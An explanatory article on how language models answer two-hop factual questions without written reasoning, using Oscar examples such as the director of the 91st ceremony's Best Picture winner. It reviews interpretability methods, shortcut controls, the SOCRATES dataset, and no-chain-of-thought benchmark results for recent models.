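# Two-Hop Factual Recall in Language Models: How They Answer Questions About Films and Awards

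## What a two-hop question asks of a language model

A two-hop question requires two facts in sequence, the first supplying the subject of the second. Researchers often give such a question to a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues, as an unfinished sentence: "The director of the film that won Best Picture at the 91st Academy Awards is". A person answering from memory would probably think of the film, *Green Book*, and then of its director, Peter Farrelly. Recent language models complete many sentences like this one immediately, without writing the film's name. A correct answer alone does not show whether the model retrieved *Green Book* internally or reached Farrelly's name some other way.

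The thing named in the question, here the 91st Academy Awards, is the *head entity*. *Green Book*, which the sentence describes without naming, is the *bridge entity*, and Peter Farrelly is the *answer entity*. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, treat each relation as a function that takes one entity to the next, and write a two-hop question as r₂(r₁(e₁)), where e₁ is the head entity. In the running example r₁ takes a ceremony to its Best Picture winner and r₂ takes a film to its director:

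r₂(r₁(91st Academy Awards)) = r₂(*Green Book*) = Peter Farrelly

*Composition* means finding the bridge entity and then using it to retrieve the answer. *Latent reasoning* is composition that happens inside the network, with no intermediate step in the output. A *chain of thought* consists of intermediate steps that the model writes before it answers.

The notation assumes that each relation returns one value. This is true of Best Picture and, for most films, of "director", but *No Country for Old Men*, another Best Picture winner, has two credited directors. Yang and colleagues kept only facts with a single or clearly best-known value. Dates can also be ambiguous. According to the Academy's page for *The 91st Academy Awards*, the ceremony took place in February 2019 and honoured films from 2018, so "the Best Picture winner of 2019" could mean *Green Book* or the next year's winner, *Parasite*.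 Giving the ceremony's number avoids this ambiguity.

Two-hop questions about films and awards can link facts in several orders, and the bridge need not be a film. A question can ask which writing award the director of *Green Book* won (Original Screenplay), which makes the bridge a person. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models for the day of the month on which the Best Actress winner for a film of 1966 was born, which goes from year to winner to birthday. He also asked who won Best Supporting Actress for a film released in 1900 plus the atomic number of curium, which is 96, so the bridge is the year 1996. The dataset of Yang and colleagues has questions that go from a character to a film to its director, such as Dominick Cobb to *Inception* to Christopher Nolan, but these make up only 94 of its 45,595 prompts. Most of what researchers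 know about two-hop recall comes from questions about other subjects.

### Inside the model

The models at issue are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a *position* in the sequence. A surname such as Farrelly may take more than one token, so researchers commonly score only the first token of an answer. At every position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of *layers*. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update for position i at layer ℓ as

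xᵢ^ℓ = xᵢ^(ℓ−1) + aᵢ^ℓ + mᵢ^ℓ

where a is the contribution of *attention* and m that of the *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron). The running total x is the *residual stream*. Attention moves information between positions, and it does so through several *attention heads* in each layer, each with its own weighting of the earlier positions. The MLP works on one position at a time, and many researchers regard it as the place where a model stores much of its factual knowledge. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

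Attention lets a position take in information from earlier positions but not from later ones. English puts the second relation first in the running example, so the model has no information about the ceremony when it processes "director". It cannot begin to identify the film before "91st", and has to find both the film and its director at that position and the few that follow, ending in "is".

*Activation patching* is the main way to test what an internal state does. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as the running example and the same sentence with "92nd" in place of "91st". *Parasite*, directed by Bong Joon Ho, won Best Picture at the 92nd Academy Awards. The researcher then reruns the model on the 91st prompt but overwrites one vector, at a chosen layer and position, with the corresponding vector from the 92nd run. If the prediction moves from Farrelly towards Bong, the answer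 depends on something in that vector, but the test doesn't show what. Patching the vector at "91st" before the first layer would also change the answer, but only because it changes the question. A patch with no effect is also hard to interpret, since the same information may have reached the output by another path.

### How a model recalls one fact

Accounts of factual recall usually start with the experiments of Geva and colleagues on two models that are now old and small, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion, 28 layers). They used about 1,200 prompts per model and kept only those the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", completed with "Apple". Recall happened in three steps. Early MLP layers added many facts about the subject at the last token of its name. Information about the relation, "is owned by", then reached the final position. Finally,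 attention in the upper layers moved the requested attribute from the subject's position to the final position.

The model builds up many more facts at the subject than it needs to answer the prompt. When Geva and colleagues converted GPT-2's vector for "Iron Man" at layer 40 into vocabulary words, the top-scoring words included Marvel, Ultron, Avenger, Tony and Stark. Across subjects, close to half of the top 50 words in the upper layers occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off a run of ten early MLP layers cut that share by about 88 percent, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30 percent. To test whether the final position gets the answer from the subject, they blocked it from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, and the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60 percent. For 68 percent of GPT-2's prompts, attention's output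 alone ranked the eventual answer above every other word in at least one layer. Converting internal vectors into words is an approximation, and a poor one in early layers, but the blocking experiments do not rely on it.

A team at Google DeepMind looked more closely at a narrower task, recalling which sport an athlete plays, in the open model Pythia 2.8B. To find the components that mattered, the team patched in activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and measured the change in the gap between the two sports' scores. The first two layers gathered the pieces of the athlete's name at its last token, and the MLPs of the next five layers looked the athlete up. One attention head in layer 16 was responsible for much of the extraction of the sport. When the team gave the model only a name, the sport could still be read from the activations at the end of the name, with only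 a small loss of accuracy. So the model looks up the sport when it reads the name, almost regardless of whether the prompt asks about sport.

Later work has made single-fact recall look less like a single lookup. Chughtai and colleagues (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found *relation heads*, attention heads that respond to the relation in a prompt and almost ignore the subject. These heads raise the scores of many answers of the right type together, which explains why wrong answers of the right type appear among a model's top guesses. In the running example, they would raise the scores of film directors in general, and other parts of the model would have to favour Farrelly. Preliminary results in the paper suggest that these heads depend more on the subject in larger models. A survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), *Opening the Black Box*, describes a 2025 study by Yu and colleagues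 in which even a single-fact query went through four stages, each in different layers. The model added information at the subject's position and extracted from it, then did the same at the relation's position. If so, recalling a single fact already uses a good part of the network's depth. None of these experiments used award questions, and I expect the broad outline to carry over to films more safely than the layer numbers.

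### Why two facts are harder than one

In the running example, the name *Green Book* never appears, so the early lookup that the Google DeepMind team observed, which starts from a name in the text, can't start for the film. The model must first recall the Best Picture winner, and according to Geva and colleagues, that kind of recall finishes in the upper layers. Each layer runs once per token, in a fixed order, so a second lookup can use only the remaining layers, which may not store who directed *Green Book* even if earlier ones do. How often the model recalls the film early enough for the second lookup has to be measured. More generally, Pan and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work in which the number of steps a model can take without writing them out depends on how many layers it has.

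Two-hop questions are hard more because one fact depends on the other than because they require two facts. Greenblatt tested this by asking models for the sum of two numbers they had to recall, such as an age at death and an atomic number. The model can look up both at the same time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7 percent of these sums right without written reasoning. He then asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals such a sum, so that one more lookup had to wait for the result, and the same model got 7.3 percent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89.0 to 36.0 percent. Part of the drop may occur because going from a number to an element is hard in itself. Still, he found that models did better at adding the results of several separate questions than at chaining the same number of lookups. The sums used ages, atomic numbers and trivia, but no facts about awards.

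A model can therefore know both facts and still fail to combine them. Press and colleagues, in 2023 work that Yang and colleagues discuss, defined the *compositionality gap* as the share of cases in which a model answers each sub-question correctly but gets the combined question wrong. They found that the gap did not shrink as models grew, because models improved faster on single facts than on combining them. Greenblatt reports much better results from models released since, so that finding describes an earlier generation.

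If the model writes the film's name before answering, most of the difficulty goes away. Suppose it first produces "The film is *Green Book*" and then names the director. The title now has its own positions in the text, and when the model processes them, the early layers can look up the film as they would any other named subject. The model then has only a one-hop question left to answer, "The director of *Green Book* is". It also gets more computation, since every token it writes brings another full pass through all the layers. The survey by Pan and colleagues describes the written steps as a kind of external memory that extends computation beyond the network's depth. Researchers who study latent reasoning therefore forbid written steps and make the model answer immediately.

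### What could produce a correct answer

Suppose a model does answer "Peter Farrelly" at once. One explanation is composition, in which the model identifies *Green Book* somewhere in its layers and uses it to retrieve the director. If so, the model should also be able to complete "The director of *Green Book* is", because the combined answer draws on that fact. A representation of *Green Book* should appear inside the network before the answer does, and replacing it with a representation of *Parasite* should change the answer to Bong Joon Ho. Editing the model so that it names someone else as the director of *Green Book* should also change its answer to the question about the ceremony. Composition should work equally well for pairs of facts that never appeared together in the training text.

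A *shortcut* is a route to the right answer that does not use the bridge entity. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues identify two sources: the head and answer entities may have appeared together in training text, or the model may guess a frequent answer. The first could affect the running example. The Academy's page for the 91st ceremony lists Peter Farrelly as a producer and a writer of *Green Book*, so his name and the ceremony's appear together in one short document. A model that had associated the two names could answer correctly without knowing who directed the film. Its accuracy should then fall on questions whose head and answer entities never appeared together in training text. Neither replacing *Green Book* inside the network nor editing the stored fact about the film's director should change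 its answer.

Wrong answers also give some evidence of how a model reached them. Alfonso Cuarón won the directing award at the 91st ceremony, for *Roma*, and Farrelly was not nominated in that category. A model that combined "director" with "91st Academy Awards" and skipped the film would tend to answer Cuarón. But a model that did identify a film first could make the same error if it mistook *Roma*, another Best Picture nominee, for the winner. At the 92nd ceremony, *Parasite* won Best Picture and Bong Joon Ho won for directing it, so skipping the film gives the right answer, and a correct reply is much weaker evidence of how the model got it.

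Some questions fall between composition and shortcut. Greenblatt left out questions about "the 17th US president" because the phrase is so common that a model may treat it as another name for Andrew Johnson. The model then still represents the bridge entity, but retrieves it as it would from a name, so a question that looks like two hops is little harder than a one-hop question. Award phrases could work the same way if they are common enough, in which case results on famous ceremonies would be a poor guide to results on obscure ones.

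Composition and a shortcut may also operate together on the same question. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so one part of the network can raise the score of "Peter" because of the ceremony while another raises it because of *Green Book*. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues doubt that a single procedure governs a large model's predictions, and they looked for signs of composition even where it might not be the main influence on the output. If both operate, a researcher should find *Green Book* inside the network, but replacing it with *Parasite* should have only a partial effect, perhaps lowering Farrelly's probability without putting Bong first. The balance should also vary with the question. A shortcut has more associations to draw on for the 92nd ceremony than for the 91st, since the Academy's page lists Bong Joon Ho under Directing, Best Picture and Original Screenplay.

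## How a model can answer correctly without the intermediate fact

A model can learn a direct link between the head and answer entities when training text repeatedly names them together, as reports on the 91st Academy Awards do with the ceremony and Peter Farrelly. Yang and colleagues call this link a *subject-object shortcut*, where the subject is the head entity and the object is the answer entity.

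*Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counted how often the first subject and final answer of multi-hop questions occur together in Wikipedia and in Dolma, a large public training corpus. Shortcuts, or direct links between the subject and the answer, correlated with these counts. The number of questions a model could answer through such links depends on its training data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) trained on a controlled set of facts in which the head and answer entities of 528 out of 6,133 held-out two-hop questions also shared a one-hop fact. A model with only these direct links would therefore get at most 8.6 percent right. Text about celebrities and prizes is much denser with links, as the figures below show.

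A model can also be right by naming a popular answer. *Schindler's List*, directed by Steven Spielberg, won Best Picture at the 66th Academy Awards. A model that knew nothing about the 66th ceremony might still say Spielberg, because his name so often follows words like "director" and "film". Yang and colleagues call this a *relation-object shortcut*, since the wording of the relation is enough to bring up the answer. A fairly easy test is to remove the number, so that the sentence reads "The director of the film that won Best Picture at the ceremony is", and see whether the model still says Spielberg. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used two stripped-down prompts to filter out shortcuts of this kind, and Yang and colleagues adopted the method. In one of their examples, the open model Qwen 2 72B correctly named Albert Einstein as the physics laureate of the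 year Turid Balke was born, 1921. It also named Einstein when the prompt was "In the year, the Nobel Prize in Physics was awarded to", which specifies no year.

Stock phrases are a less clear-cut case. The model still uses the bridge entity but may find it in a single step, as with "the 17th US president". *Parasite* was the first film not in English to win Best Picture, and writers have described it that way so often that the description works almost like a second title. Yang and colleagues guard against a similar problem, in which a name gives away the bridge entity, as "University of Washington" does in a question that goes through the United States.

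### What a split between two prizes can show

The same film often wins both Best Picture and the directing award, so a model can often correctly name the director of a Best Picture winner by naming that year's directing winner. The table compares this shortcut with composition and one other route.

| Route to an answer | 91st ceremony | 92nd ceremony |
|---|---|---|
| Find the Best Picture winner, then its director | Peter Farrelly (right) | Bong Joon Ho (right) |
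| Name the winner of the directing award | Alfonso Cuarón (wrong) | Bong Joon Ho (right) |
| Name the best-known director among the people who received Best Picture | Peter Farrelly (right) | Bong Joon Ho (right) |

On a test of randomly chosen ceremonies, a model could score well by reciting Best Director winners, because in most years that gives the right name. This fails only when Best Picture and Best Director go to different films, as they did at the 91st ceremony.

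Even when Best Picture and the directing award go to different films, a model could answer correctly without identifying the Best Picture winner. Best Picture goes to a film's producers, and the five who received it for *Green Book* were Jim Burke, Charles B. Wessler, Brian Currie, Nick Vallelonga and Farrelly, who is the best known of them as a director. If the word "director" raises the scores of directors in general, as the relation heads described earlier would do, and "Best Picture" and "91st" together raise the scores of these five people, Farrelly's name could score highest, although nothing in the network has represented *Green Book* or looked up who directed it. Cuarón would be a strong rival, since he won for both directing and cinematography that night and was a losing Best Picture nominee as a producer of *Roma*. Which of the two scores higher would depend on how strongly the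 model ties each name to the words "Best Picture". The answer "Farrelly" is therefore good evidence against the directing-award shortcut but weak evidence for composition.

Some ceremonies make a harder test. *Driving Miss Daisy* won Best Picture at the 62nd Academy Awards, but its director, Bruce Beresford, was neither a producer nor a writer of the film and wasn't nominated for directing it, so his name isn't on the list of winners and nominees. Longer articles about the ceremony do mention him, often because he wasn't nominated, so a model may still be able to use the shortcut, though the link is weaker.

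### The compositionality gap

Researchers first measured failures to combine facts, and only later asked how the successes came about. Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family, with models of up to 175 billion parameters, on two-hop questions that included a set about celebrities. Written as a formula, their compositionality gap is

gap = 1 − (both facts and the two-hop question right) / (both facts right)

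Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap again on newer models and a wider range of tasks. They gave each model ten worked examples followed by a bare input, such as a book title for which it had to produce the author's birth year. Averaged over four tasks, the gap fell from 72 percent for the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39 percent for the largest (405 billion), with no improvement between the 70 billion and the instruction-tuned 405 billion versions. OpenAI's o4-mini, which could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning first, had a gap of 18 percent, against 49 percent for GPT-4o, which answered without that reasoning. These averages mix facts with arithmetic and translation, and none of the four tasks involves films. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) still begins its account of two-hop reasoning with the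 gap, but adds that later studies found the failures to be unstable across domains and settings.

A shortcut makes the gap smaller, because the measure counts a lucky or memorised answer as a success. Khandelwal and Pavlick's film task goes from a film to its director to the director's birth year, for example from *Cape Fear* to Martin Scorsese to 1942. When they read the internal states of Llama 3 (3 billion parameters) on questions it had answered correctly, they found no decodable sign of the director before the birth year appeared. Across tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to how clearly the intermediate entity showed up. Their readout can miss information that the model stores in some other form, although a second readout gave similar results. These findings suggest that a small model can answer film questions correctly without anything that looks like composition.

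The questions Press and colleagues asked were also open to shortcuts. Yang and colleagues searched Dolma for documents that contained both the head and the answer entity of each question in the celebrity set, and found at least one for 85 percent of the 8,693 questions. The figure was 100 percent for questions about the capital of a person's country, 88 percent for the literature laureate of a person's birth year, and 81 percent for that year's winner of the Masters golf tournament. A single shared document does not prove that a model learned the link, so the share of questions that models answered by a shortcut is probably much lower than 85 percent.

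### Questions with the shortcuts removed

To measure composition without this help, Yang and colleagues built a dataset called SOCRATES from pairs of facts in Wikidata, a public database. The facts in each pair share a bridge entity, such as a person's birth year and the host country of that year's Summer Olympics. They looked for facts that are each well known but that ordinary text seldom combines. They left out relations that tie the head directly to the answer, such as going from a novel to its main character to the character's creator, and individual questions where some other fact connects the two ends. For example, Scarlett Johansson was born in 1984, when the United States hosted the Summer Olympics, but a model could get the host right just by knowing that she was born in the United States. For questions that go through a country, they asked two other language models to guess the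 country from the name of the person or university, and removed the question if either guessed correctly.

About 100,000 questions remained. The team then searched six public training corpora, which together hold roughly 4.8 billion different documents, and excluded any question whose head and answer entities appeared together in even one document, under any of the names Wikidata lists for them. This left about 32,000 questions. The team then removed many of those with a year as the bridge, leaving 7,232 questions whose bridges are countries, cities, universities or years.

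The running example could not have passed this search, because a single report naming both the 91st Academy Awards and Peter Farrelly would have removed it. None of the 17 question types that passed is about films.

Scoring involved two more exclusions, made separately for each model. A question is *guessable* for a model if the model still gives the right answer after the researchers take out the head entity, or the whole description of the bridge. It is *unusable* if the model lists several candidates or writes out the bridge entity before the answer. On the questions left over, the score is

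latent composability = (both facts and the two-hop question right) / (both facts right)

This measure is one minus the compositionality gap, computed after the researchers tried to remove the shortcuts. Instruction-tuned models tend to add explanations to their answers, so the researchers told them to fill in a blank and write nothing else.

The tests covered 41 models from nine families, all from 2024 or earlier, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and open models with up to 123 billion parameters. The two best models scored as follows.

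| Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Bridge is a country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Bridge is a year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

The overall figure is low mainly because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions go through a year and only 166 go through a country. Yang and colleagues point out that a dataset made up mostly of country questions would have given the same models a far higher figure. The figure of over 80 percent comes from a small sample, and every question in it has a narrow kind of answer, such as a national anthem, a country's numeric code or its founding year.

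The researchers are unsure why countries do so well. They guess that training text more often presents facts about countries together or already combined, but they have not tested this. They also cite theoretical work by Peng and colleagues, limited to single-layer transformers, in which composition is harder through relations like those involving years.

Chain of thought made the difference between bridge types much smaller. GPT-4o reached 92.8 percent over the whole dataset when it could write out its steps, compared with 7.6 percent when it could not, and almost no question was answerable without steps but not with them. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed with written steps, 96 percent of its failures came from writing the wrong bridge entity. When prompted to reason step by step "only internally", with a hint about which intermediate fact to use, it reached 6.1 percent. The models could recall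 the facts and combine them in writing. Model size helped latent reasoning only a little. On questions whose component facts both models could recall, GPT-4o scored 6.7 points higher than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

To test how much the precautions mattered, Yang and colleagues made a second dataset with nearly the same mix of question types but no filtering, and scored it without the exclusions. Latent composability was about three times as high. They conclude that ignoring shortcuts leads to overestimates of the ability to compose. That is probably right, but the comparison may exaggerate the effect. A search for shared documents removes famous people and institutions more often than obscure ones. Models may be worse at combining facts about obscure head entities even when they know each fact. If so, part of the threefold difference is not due to shortcuts.

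### Prize questions

Most questions in SOCRATES are about prizes, but none are about film awards. By the published counts, 4,187 are about Nobel laureates and 931 about winners of the Masters. The model must first find a year, usually a person's birth year, and then that year's winner. Qwen 2 72B correctly named Linus Pauling as the chemistry laureate for 1954, the year the musician Ryan Cayabyab was born. It failed on a question about the founding year of Nyenrode Business University in the Netherlands. Asked separately, it gave 1946 as the founding year and Hermann Hesse as the 1946 literature laureate, but it answered the combined question with Albert Camus.

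Yang and colleagues do not give a separate score for questions about prizes, but it can't have been high. Prizes make up nearly three quarters of the questions that go through a year. Even if all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's successes on year questions had been about prizes, its success rate on prizes would have been only about 9 percent, assuming it knew the facts behind prizes and other events equally often.

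That is a poor result for 2024 models, but it does not carry over directly to the director of a Best Picture winner. In the Nobel questions the bridge is a year and the prize is the second fact, whereas in the running example the prize comes first and the bridge is a film. A year is linked to thousands of people and events, while a film usually has one director and its title is much more distinctive to look up. Greenblatt's number-based award questions, where the bridge is often a year, are closer in form to the Nobel ones.

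### Can anyone show that two names never met in training?

All of this depends on the head and answer entities never having appeared together in training, which outsiders cannot check for most of the 41 models. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the training data for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* that this makes the cause of failures in proprietary models impossible to diagnose, and they train small models on invented people instead. The same problem applies to correct answers, which might come from a document that is in OpenAI's corpus but in none of the six public ones.

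Yang and colleagues accept that they can't rule out shared documents, but they give several reasons to trust their approximation. They excluded a question if the two names appeared together in any document, which is stricter than necessary because models usually train on stretches of text shorter than a whole document. They also ran a check on the country questions, where the high scores were. They used Google Search, which they estimate indexes about 400 billion documents, to remove every question whose head and answer entities appeared together on any indexed page. Only five models had at least 30 questions left to score, and their latent composability fell by an average of 3 percent of its earlier value. If shared web pages had been producing the high scores, removing those questions should have lowered latent composability much more. The check can't reach private data and doesn't cover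 the year questions, but scores on the year questions were low, so there is little for a shortcut to explain.

Developers may also have trained the models on synthetic text generated from a database like Wikidata, and that text could state the combined facts outright. Yang and colleagues think this is unlikely because the models would then do well without written steps, and they mostly don't. Their argument is reasonable for the year questions but less convincing for the country questions, where the models do very well. A search of the public web would not find such synthetic text.

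The researchers also looked inside one model, Mistral 7B, for signs of the bridge entity. They took the internal vector at the end of a phrase such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born", inserted it into an unrelated prompt made up of short descriptions of named things, and checked whether the model went on to write "1984". Among questions where the model knew both facts, this method, called Patchscopes, recovered the bridge more often when it was a country than when it was a year. Models are also better at answering the country questions, so this is what one would expect if they combine the two facts. But a comparison between types of question does not show that any particular answer depended on the bridge.

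The best evidence against the objection comes from OLMo 7B, an open model whose developers have released its training text in order, along with 557 saved copies from different points in training. Yang and colleagues could therefore verify that the head and answer entities never shared a training sequence. They found 110 questions for which the model got both component facts right at some point and never seemed to be guessing. It answered 13 of the two-hop questions correctly at some point, 12 of them only after it had learned both facts, as we would expect if it were composing them. The model also had no text from which to learn a direct link between head and answer. These 13 questions from one small model show that ordinary training can produce latent composition, but they are too few to show how common it is, and Yang and colleagues make no quantitative claim from them.

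A search for shared documents would throw out almost every film question like the running example, because coverage of a well-known ceremony nearly always names the winning film's director. To study such questions, a researcher has to describe the ceremony or the year in a way that training text is unlikely to contain, or else examine what happens inside the network.

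## How well recent models answer award questions without written reasoning

If a question connects facts in a way that nobody is likely to have written down, researchers have less need to search the training text for documents that contain the facts together. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani wrote 24 such questions and tested two OpenAI models on them, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Subramani told the models to give the final answer as their first token. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 samples from each model, and Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question.

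Four of the questions are versions of the same question. The simplest starts from the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. The model has to count the letters in his surname and then name the element with that atomic number. Each harder version replaces a name with a description, which adds a step.

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
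| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As above, but "the longest river flowing through Ulm" replaces the Danube | 62% | 4% |
| As above, but "the birth city of Albert Einstein" replaces Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Subramani roughly estimates that Astra can handle four or five hops when at least one needs a fairly rare fact, and that Sol can handle two or three. Each percentage comes from asking one question 20 or 50 times, so it shows how consistently a model answers that question. Twenty-four questions are too few to estimate accuracy on such questions in general. Subramani also suspects that the hop counts in the published charts are off by one.

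*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (CoT stands for chain of thought) reports a second test of Astra, a set of 1,000 "n-hop lookup" questions that is one of the paper's 37 benchmarks. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 answered 63 percent of them correctly, and Astra answered all of them, including chains of ten steps. If the prompt supplies the links in these chains, as the name suggests, the result shows that Astra can follow a long chain but is little evidence of whether it can recall the links from memory.

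Astra's architecture may explain part of the improvement. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra is a looped transformer, so it sends its vectors through some of the same layers more than once before it chooses a token. If the model retrieves the first fact only after the layers that store the second have run, looping lets it use those layers again. Subramani favours this explanation, although the loops at most double the number of sequential steps the model can take. Subramani says OpenAI instead attributes the gain to a more intelligent model, but that doesn't explain how the model does more lookups. Comparing Astra with Sol can't show which explanation is right, because the two models differ in many ways besides the loop.

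None of the seven questions that Subramani prints is about a film or an award. A model that can get from Ulm to a chemical element without written reasoning could probably also get from a ceremony to a film to its director, but that is an extrapolation. The most detailed results on awards are for older models, from a test that Greenblatt published in January 2026.

### How Greenblatt built the questions

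Greenblatt built his questions from templates. Each question starts with a whole number, such as the atomic number of an element, the age at which a famous person died, the number of seats a US state has in the House of Representatives, or a piece of trivia like the number of plays Shakespeare wrote. The next template uses that number, n, in a question such as which state was the nth to join the union, which element has atomic number n, or who won a certain prize in the year 1900 + n. The prizes are the four acting Oscars, Miss America, and the Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry, literature and peace. He kept only Nobel years with a single winner.

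Another template can link a state to its motto, flower or number of counties, or an Oscar or Nobel winner to the year or day of the month they were born. Greenblatt left out the birthdays of Miss America winners because models often haven't memorised them. The answer about a birthday is a number, so it can be used in another template, and he made chains of up to four hops this way.

One two-hop question mentioned earlier adds curium's atomic number, 96, to 1900 and asks who won Best Supporting Actress for a film released in that year. The winner was Juliette Binoche, for *The English Patient*. The head entity is curium, the bridge entity is the year 1996 and the answer entity is Binoche. The phrase "a film released in" avoids the ambiguity of award years, since the ceremony held in 1996 honoured films of 1995 and Mira Sorvino won. The model can answer without retrieving any film, because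 lists of winners link the year directly to Binoche.

The answer to the question about the birthday of the Best Actress winner for a film of 1966 is 27, because Elizabeth Taylor won for *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?* and was born on 27 February. Here the year is the head entity and the bridge is a person. Again the model can skip the film, but it must get from an award to a name that isn't in the question and then recall a fact about that person. This makes the Taylor question more like the running example, which goes from the award to *Green Book* to Farrelly. The curium question is more like the Nobel questions in SOCRATES, whose bridge is also a year. The best models of 2024 answered only about 6 percent of the year questions in that dataset.

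Greenblatt chose templates with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5 percent, and he applied the same rule to the intermediate values. As a check, he notes that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model that should be reasonably good at guessing, scored very low on the two-hop questions. Unlike Yang and colleagues, he did not search a training corpus for shared documents. To guard against shortcuts, he relies on the combinations being unlikely, since text that mentions curium, for example, hardly ever mentions Juliette Binoche.

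An alternative is to teach a model invented facts, which rules out memorised combinations. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes such an experiment with Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. Greenblatt preferred facts that models already know, because models seem much worse at combining invented facts learned late, through extra training.

He also checked whether Claude Opus 4.5 knew the facts. It got 99.7 percent of the single steps right when asked each one separately, and 96.8 percent of the full questions right when it could reason first. So when it fails to answer a full question without written reasoning, it nearly always knows each fact and could have combined them in writing. He checked only that model, and a weaker one may also fail because it doesn't know who won.

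Before each question, Greenblatt showed the model other questions from the dataset with their bare answers, a method known as *few-shot prompting*. He used 20 examples for Google's Gemini models and 10 by default for other models. With these examples, the model learns to reply with only the answer. A reply that named the year or the winner before giving the answer would count as wrong.

### What the models scored

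Greenblatt asked the questions with and without *filler tokens*, irrelevant text placed between the question and the answer. He used the numbers from 1 to 300. Because the filler is part of the prompt, the model can't use it to write down intermediate results.

| Model | Two-hop, no filler | Two-hop, filler | Three-hop, no filler | Three-hop, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
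| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% (single figure) | | 3.9% (single figure) | |

Greenblatt gives one figure per question length for GPT-4. In his comparison of a wider range of models, he tried adding filler, including five copies of the question, and doing neither, then used the option that worked best for each model. GPT-4's figures are therefore probably its best across these options. Progress between releases was uneven, and Opus 4 did better than the later Opus 4.5.

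On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 60 percent on two-hop questions to 34 percent on three-hop questions. If it had fallen by the same proportion again, the model would have answered almost one in five four-hop questions correctly. Its near-chance score looks more like the result of a limit on how many lookups fit into one pass through the network than of a steady risk of error at each step.

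Another experiment separated recalling facts from chaining them. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table for every hop, listing, for example, the physics laureate of each possible year, so the model only had to match strings. When he repeated the question and the tables, it got all the two-hop and three-hop questions right and more than 75 percent of the four-hop ones. The same model scores near chance on four-hop questions from memory, so the difficulty lies mostly in recalling facts one after another.

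### Are award questions easier or harder than the rest?

Greenblatt does not give a separate score for award questions, but one of his side experiments is relevant. He built a two-hop set from facts he considered more prominent, keeping only questions whose second step asks for a US state or a chemical element, so it contained no awards. On this set, Opus 4's accuracy with filler rose from 31 to 52 percent, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60 to 53 percent. He suggests, with low confidence, that Gemini 3 Pro is much better than other models at recalling facts about award winners. That would fit both changes, since dropping the awards would then remove questions that Gemini answered well and Opus 4 answered poorly. However, the worked examples in the prompt also changed, and that alone may explain the change in Gemini's scores.

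He also lists ten three-hop questions that Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly and ten that it got wrong, and sees no strong pattern in them. Among the award questions, though, Gemini correctly answered eight of the nine that give the year as 1900 plus a number, and none of the four that give the number of the ceremony instead.

In one of the correct cases, Michael Faraday's age at death, 75, leads to 1975, then to the Best Actor winner for that year's films, Jack Nicholson, and then to his year of birth, 1937. In one of the wrong cases, the atomic number of protactinium, 91, leads to the 91st Academy Awards, then to the Best Actor winner, Rami Malek, and then to the day of the month he was born, May 12. Thirteen questions are far too few to establish that ceremony numbers are harder for models than years, but it is plausible that they are. Writers usually identify Oscar winners by year, so a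 model may first have to convert a ceremony number into a year, which would add a hop that the question's author did not count. The running example also gives a ceremony number.

### How much the Gemini scores can bear

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, but it has no setting to turn reasoning off. Greenblatt instead wrote the beginning of its reply himself so that the model would continue with the answer. He did this through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. The 20 worked examples also made reasoning much rarer. Gemini could still have reasoned without OpenRouter reporting it, and Greenblatt estimates a slightly less than 10 percent chance that this seriously inflated the scores.

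There are good reasons for that low figure. Greenblatt limited each reply to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, and a much higher limit did not change the scores substantially. Gemini also scored at chance on four-hop questions, which it should have answered easily if it had been using hidden reasoning. The unusual set-up may even have lowered its scores, because models do not normally have to continue a reply that someone else began.

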